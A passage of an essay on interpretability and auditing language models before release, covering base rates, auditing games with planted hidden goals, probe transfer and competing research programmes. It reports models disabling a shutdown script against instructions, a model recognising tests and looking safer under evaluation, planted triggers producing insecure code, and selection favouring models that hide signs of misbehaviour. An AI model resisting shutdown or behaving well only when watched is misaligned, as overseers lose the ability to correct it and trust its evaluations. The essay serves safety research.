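Researchers can intervene exactly on a network's activations, but not yet on its concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, because researchers have to infer both from what they can measure. Two researchers with the same perfect record of a network's activations could still disagree about its features.

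Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that a correct low-level explanation may be hard or impossible to turn into a higher-level one. This weakens the hope that enough measurement will produce general laws by itself.

Unlike astronomers and zoologists, interpretability researchers study objects that people make. They can therefore design networks in which a useful regularity is more likely to hold, for example by training a model to use fewer connections so that its circuits are easier to trace. Such a regularity would be partly a product of engineering, and it would last only as long as developers kept building networks that way.

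## Which kind of knowledge helps in checking a deployed model

Before a company releases a language model, its staff or outside assessors check whether the model is safe enough to use. Suppose an assessor suspects that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. The assessor can examine this model directly or rely on what researchers have learned from other models.

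### Why an assessor needs particular facts

A release decision concerns one set of weights. Even if 99 in 100 models trained a certain way are sound, the model being released may not be.

A rare fault also hardly affects the averages that many general laws describe. If the phrase occurs in one prompt in a million and raises the loss by 10 on those prompts, the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics favours accurate predictions of average cases over strict limits on the worst case, whereas the assessor is looking for a worst case. Ordinary testing is likely to miss the fault too, since 100,000 random prompts would have only about a 10% chance of including the phrase. Someone who could find the mechanism in the weights would not have to guess the phrase first.

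An explanation that is correct for one model can also mislead an assessor about another. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., December 2025) describes tests in which a model solves maths problems and learns that it will soon be shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked them to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally disabled the script even with the clearer prompt, so an assessor who assumed that all such behaviour was confusion would have been wrong about those models.

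### Why models' short lives favour general knowledge

Findings about one model lose value when another replaces it. If researchers need three months to analyse a model, its successor may appear before they finish, and they would have to start again unless some of their findings applied to the new model.

The short life of models is a strong reason to generalise findings that take a lot of work to reproduce, but a weaker one to generalise measurements that are easy to repeat. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations, with a few hundred labelled examples. Doing this for each release takes little effort compared with tracing a circuit of 26 attention heads. The argument is also weaker for models that stay in use for years after newer ones are released, because facts about them remain useful for that long.

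### Combining the two

An assessor needs general knowledge even to interpret a test of one model. In this invented example, 1% of models trained a certain way have a hidden fault. A test flags 90% of the faulty models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. For 10,000 such models, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
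| All models | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

A flagged model has a 90/585, or about 15%, chance of being faulty. Most flagged models are sound because sound models are much more common than faulty ones. A model that passes still has about a 0.1% chance of being faulty.

The 1% comes from research on a population of models. Researchers would have to train many models the same way, or find many that developers had already trained, and count the faulty ones. The 90% and 5% come from running the test on models whose condition researchers already know, and only the flag comes from studying the model about to be released.

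The probability that a flagged model is faulty depends heavily on the base rate. If 0.1% of models were faulty instead of 1%, that probability would be about 2%, and if 10% were faulty, it would be 67%. For a large model that a company trains only once, researchers would have to estimate the base rate from smaller or older models, which may not be a good guide.

Further evidence about the particular model can outweigh an uncertain base rate, so general knowledge is most useful while the direct evidence is still weak. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise from 15% to 77%, provided the two tests make mistakes independently. If the assessor then found the phrase and watched the model write insecure code in response to it, the base rate would no longer matter.

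### Auditing experiments

To measure how often a test catches faulty models, researchers need models with known faults. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, some researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. Google DeepMind regards this as a test of whether people can understand what is happening inside a model, and cites finding a hidden goal as one of the successes of sparse autoencoders.

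The searchers also had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious and had been used for fine-tuning. Some solutions were therefore essentially a sophisticated text search, which Google DeepMind doubts would work on a real hidden goal. The experiment is good evidence that people can find a planted goal under these conditions, but it can't show how often they would find one that training produced by accident.

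Later researchers have run many such experiments, which they call auditing games. They usually score an interpretability tool by how much better an auditor does with it than without it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses the same approach, warns that it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to behaviours nobody planted.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a strong reason for this doubt. They trained undesired behaviours into models in several ways, then tried to detect them with four techniques, including steering (adding a direction to a model's activations) and the Jacobian lens. How easily the techniques detected a behaviour depended on the behaviour itself, the model's design, the training objective and how the researchers generated the training data. Large differences remained after they allowed for how strongly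 each model showed the behaviour. Models were often harder to interpret when the researchers mixed the behaviour into more realistic training instead of adding it at the end by fine-tuning, the usual method.

These differences could badly distort the probabilities in the example. Suppose the test catches 90% of planted faults but only 30% of natural ones. A flagged model would then have about a 6% chance of being faulty, rather than 15%. A model that passed would have a 0.7% chance of being faulty, about seven times what the assessor believed.

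Auditors may also succeed because a model describes its own behaviour when asked. *Pando* (2026) presents a way to separate this effect from the tools' contribution. Researchers fine-tune a model to make yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule about ten named fields, like those on a form. Every auditor sees the model's decisions on the same ten random cases, and some also see an interpretability tool's results for those cases. All the auditors then predict the model's decisions on new cases. If those with the tool predict no better, the tool has added nothing to what they could learn from the model's outputs.

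### What interpretability added to a real audit

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025 involved a problem that arose naturally instead of a planted one. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model's ability to recognise tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

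The assessors needed this particular fact and could not have obtained it from a law about other models. Finding it didn't require a complete account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had spent years developing, did no better than the simple direction.

The 8% does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The direction might contain something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but says researchers should check for it, and also calls current alignment tests highly contrived. We can be more confident that the original score of 0% was not good evidence of safety.

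The finding concerns one model, but the method may apply to others. Assessors can look for a similar direction in the next model, even if it isn't identical, and check whether subtracting it changes the results.

### Whether probes transfer between models

An assessor could save some of this work if a probe trained on one model also worked on its successors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested this with four base models, trained only to predict text. Each had two successors, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model to separate harmful requests from safe ones that used similar words, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" He then applied the probe unchanged to both successors.

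He measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, and their scores on the successors differed from these by −0.011 to +0.027. New probes trained on the successors scored only about 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the old ones.

The probes kept working even though the direction from the average safe request to the average harmful one had rotated by 17° to 35°. This may be partly because a probe responds only to changes along its own direction, so some of the rotation may not affect it. A researcher who looked only at the angle might have discarded a useful probe.

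The threshold for flagging a request was much less reliable. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful requests in the original dataset, it caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. At their default threshold, the base-model probes also wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the second dataset's harmless but alarming-sounding requests, so the probes may partly detect whether a request sounds harmful. The threshold failed on a new dataset, not a new model, but an assessor still can't assume that published error rates will hold for the requests a new model receives.

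These successors were closely related because they all started from the base model's weights. Tsatsos notes that in a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, directions for detecting planted misbehaviour worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a harder comparison between models from three families: Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A direction from one model has no meaning in another until researchers translate it, so they fitted a linear map between each pair of models using 12,800 neutral texts. They then translated probes for truthfulness and for positive sentiment, and measured

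share kept = (AUC of translated probe − 0.5) / (AUC of the target model's own probe − 0.5)

If the target's own probe scores 0.97 and the translated one 0.90, the share is 0.40/0.47, or 85%. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% across all 12 combinations of models and property. Directions for changing a model's behaviour kept 44% to 93% of their effect, and transferred worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 combinations. The evidence for this difference is only suggestive, because nine combinations were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The maps may also have caused some of the loss.

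Even within one model, the direction that best detected a property was not the one that best changed it. The directions found by the best truthfulness probes had only 21% to 64% as much effect on the answers as the simple difference between average activations for true and false statements. An assessor therefore can't assume that a direction that reliably detects a fault will also correct it.

In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million weights to one with 160 million worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about programming code or identifying languages. Retraining the probes on the larger model restored their performance. It makes sense for an assessor to try an old probe first, but to check it against known examples on the new model before relying on it.

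### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to try to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now argues that researchers should choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for a future problem. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and developing more complicated ones only when those fail.

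Its best argument is that researchers can easily mistake a better score on their own measures for better understanding. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly on reducing their error in reproducing a model's activations, but nobody knew how small that error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team learned more when it tested a specific prediction, that probes built from sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

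Supporters of the ambitious programme reply that a method that passes current tests can still fail on future models. A commenter on the programme's main statement adds that many pragmatic methods look for a sign of misbehaviour and then select or train models to show less of it. This can favour models that hide the sign, much as a government's attempt to exploit the Phillips curve changed the behaviour that the curve depended on.

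### The ambitious programme

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Leo Gao, 2025) is the main statement of the case for fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao's best argument is that researchers who know why a safety method works can tell which changes in future models would break it, whereas if they know only that it has worked so far, it may fail without warning. He compares working without that understanding to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away.

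Gao also argues, against critics, that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much performance falls. He admits that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

Gao's evidence of progress comes from training models with few connections. The circuit that identifies indirect objects in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. Gao says his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity in its own models with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team built these new models to be easy to interpret, so an assessor can't use their circuits to check a model that a company trained in the ordinary way unless researchers can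 extend the method to existing models, as Gao hopes.

Google DeepMind replies that complete reverse-engineering still seems far off, partly because other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one, as the backup name movers do. It also doubts that anyone can tell which foundational findings will carry over to very different systems. It thinks that if the first truly dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble current language models, so studying the newest models is a reasonable way to prepare. It thinks most additional researchers would achieve more with the pragmatic approach, though it doesn't want ambitious work to stop.

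Both programmes seek particular and general knowledge. Google DeepMind studies problems in specific models, but says that when a model is far from future systems, the main lesson is usually which methods work. Gao studies small models closely, hoping to find patterns that recur in larger ones. For a release decision in the next few weeks, Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach has the better record, because it has already changed the interpretation of a real audit. That record is little evidence of whether the same methods will work on a model that hides its faults well, which is the case that concerns Gao most.

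### Whether automation would make generalising unnecessary

Models are short-lived, but if software could map each new network in a day, an assessor would have less need for findings from older ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an automated agent that already does parts of this work. At each step it chooses a tool, writes the prompts it needs and uses the results to decide what to do next. It can, for example, replace an activation with one from a contrasting prompt, as Wang and colleagues did by hand.

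Trott replies that researchers would still want a theory of what makes two models alike, partly to give them a shared vocabulary for comparing so many maps. That would matter little to an assessor who needs an accurate map of only one model.

More practically, general knowledge helps the assessor judge how far to trust the software. An automated map could miss the fault, or give only one of several explanations that fit the same network. To estimate how often this happens, researchers have to run the software on many models with known mechanisms, then argue that the new model is similar enough for the error rates to apply. The tools also depend on general assumptions. The logit lens, one of the agent's tools, converts activations from a middle layer into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer, so its results are misleading if the middle layer represents information differently.

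Software cannot analyze a model that has not been trained yet. A developer choosing between two training procedures, or a government writing rules for next year's models, therefore has to predict what the future models will be like.

Automation would make such predictions easier to test. If software that could reliably detect a fault checked 1,000 models trained the same way and found it in ten, the estimated base rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Someone assessing a large commercial model would still have to judge whether an estimate from smaller models applied to it.
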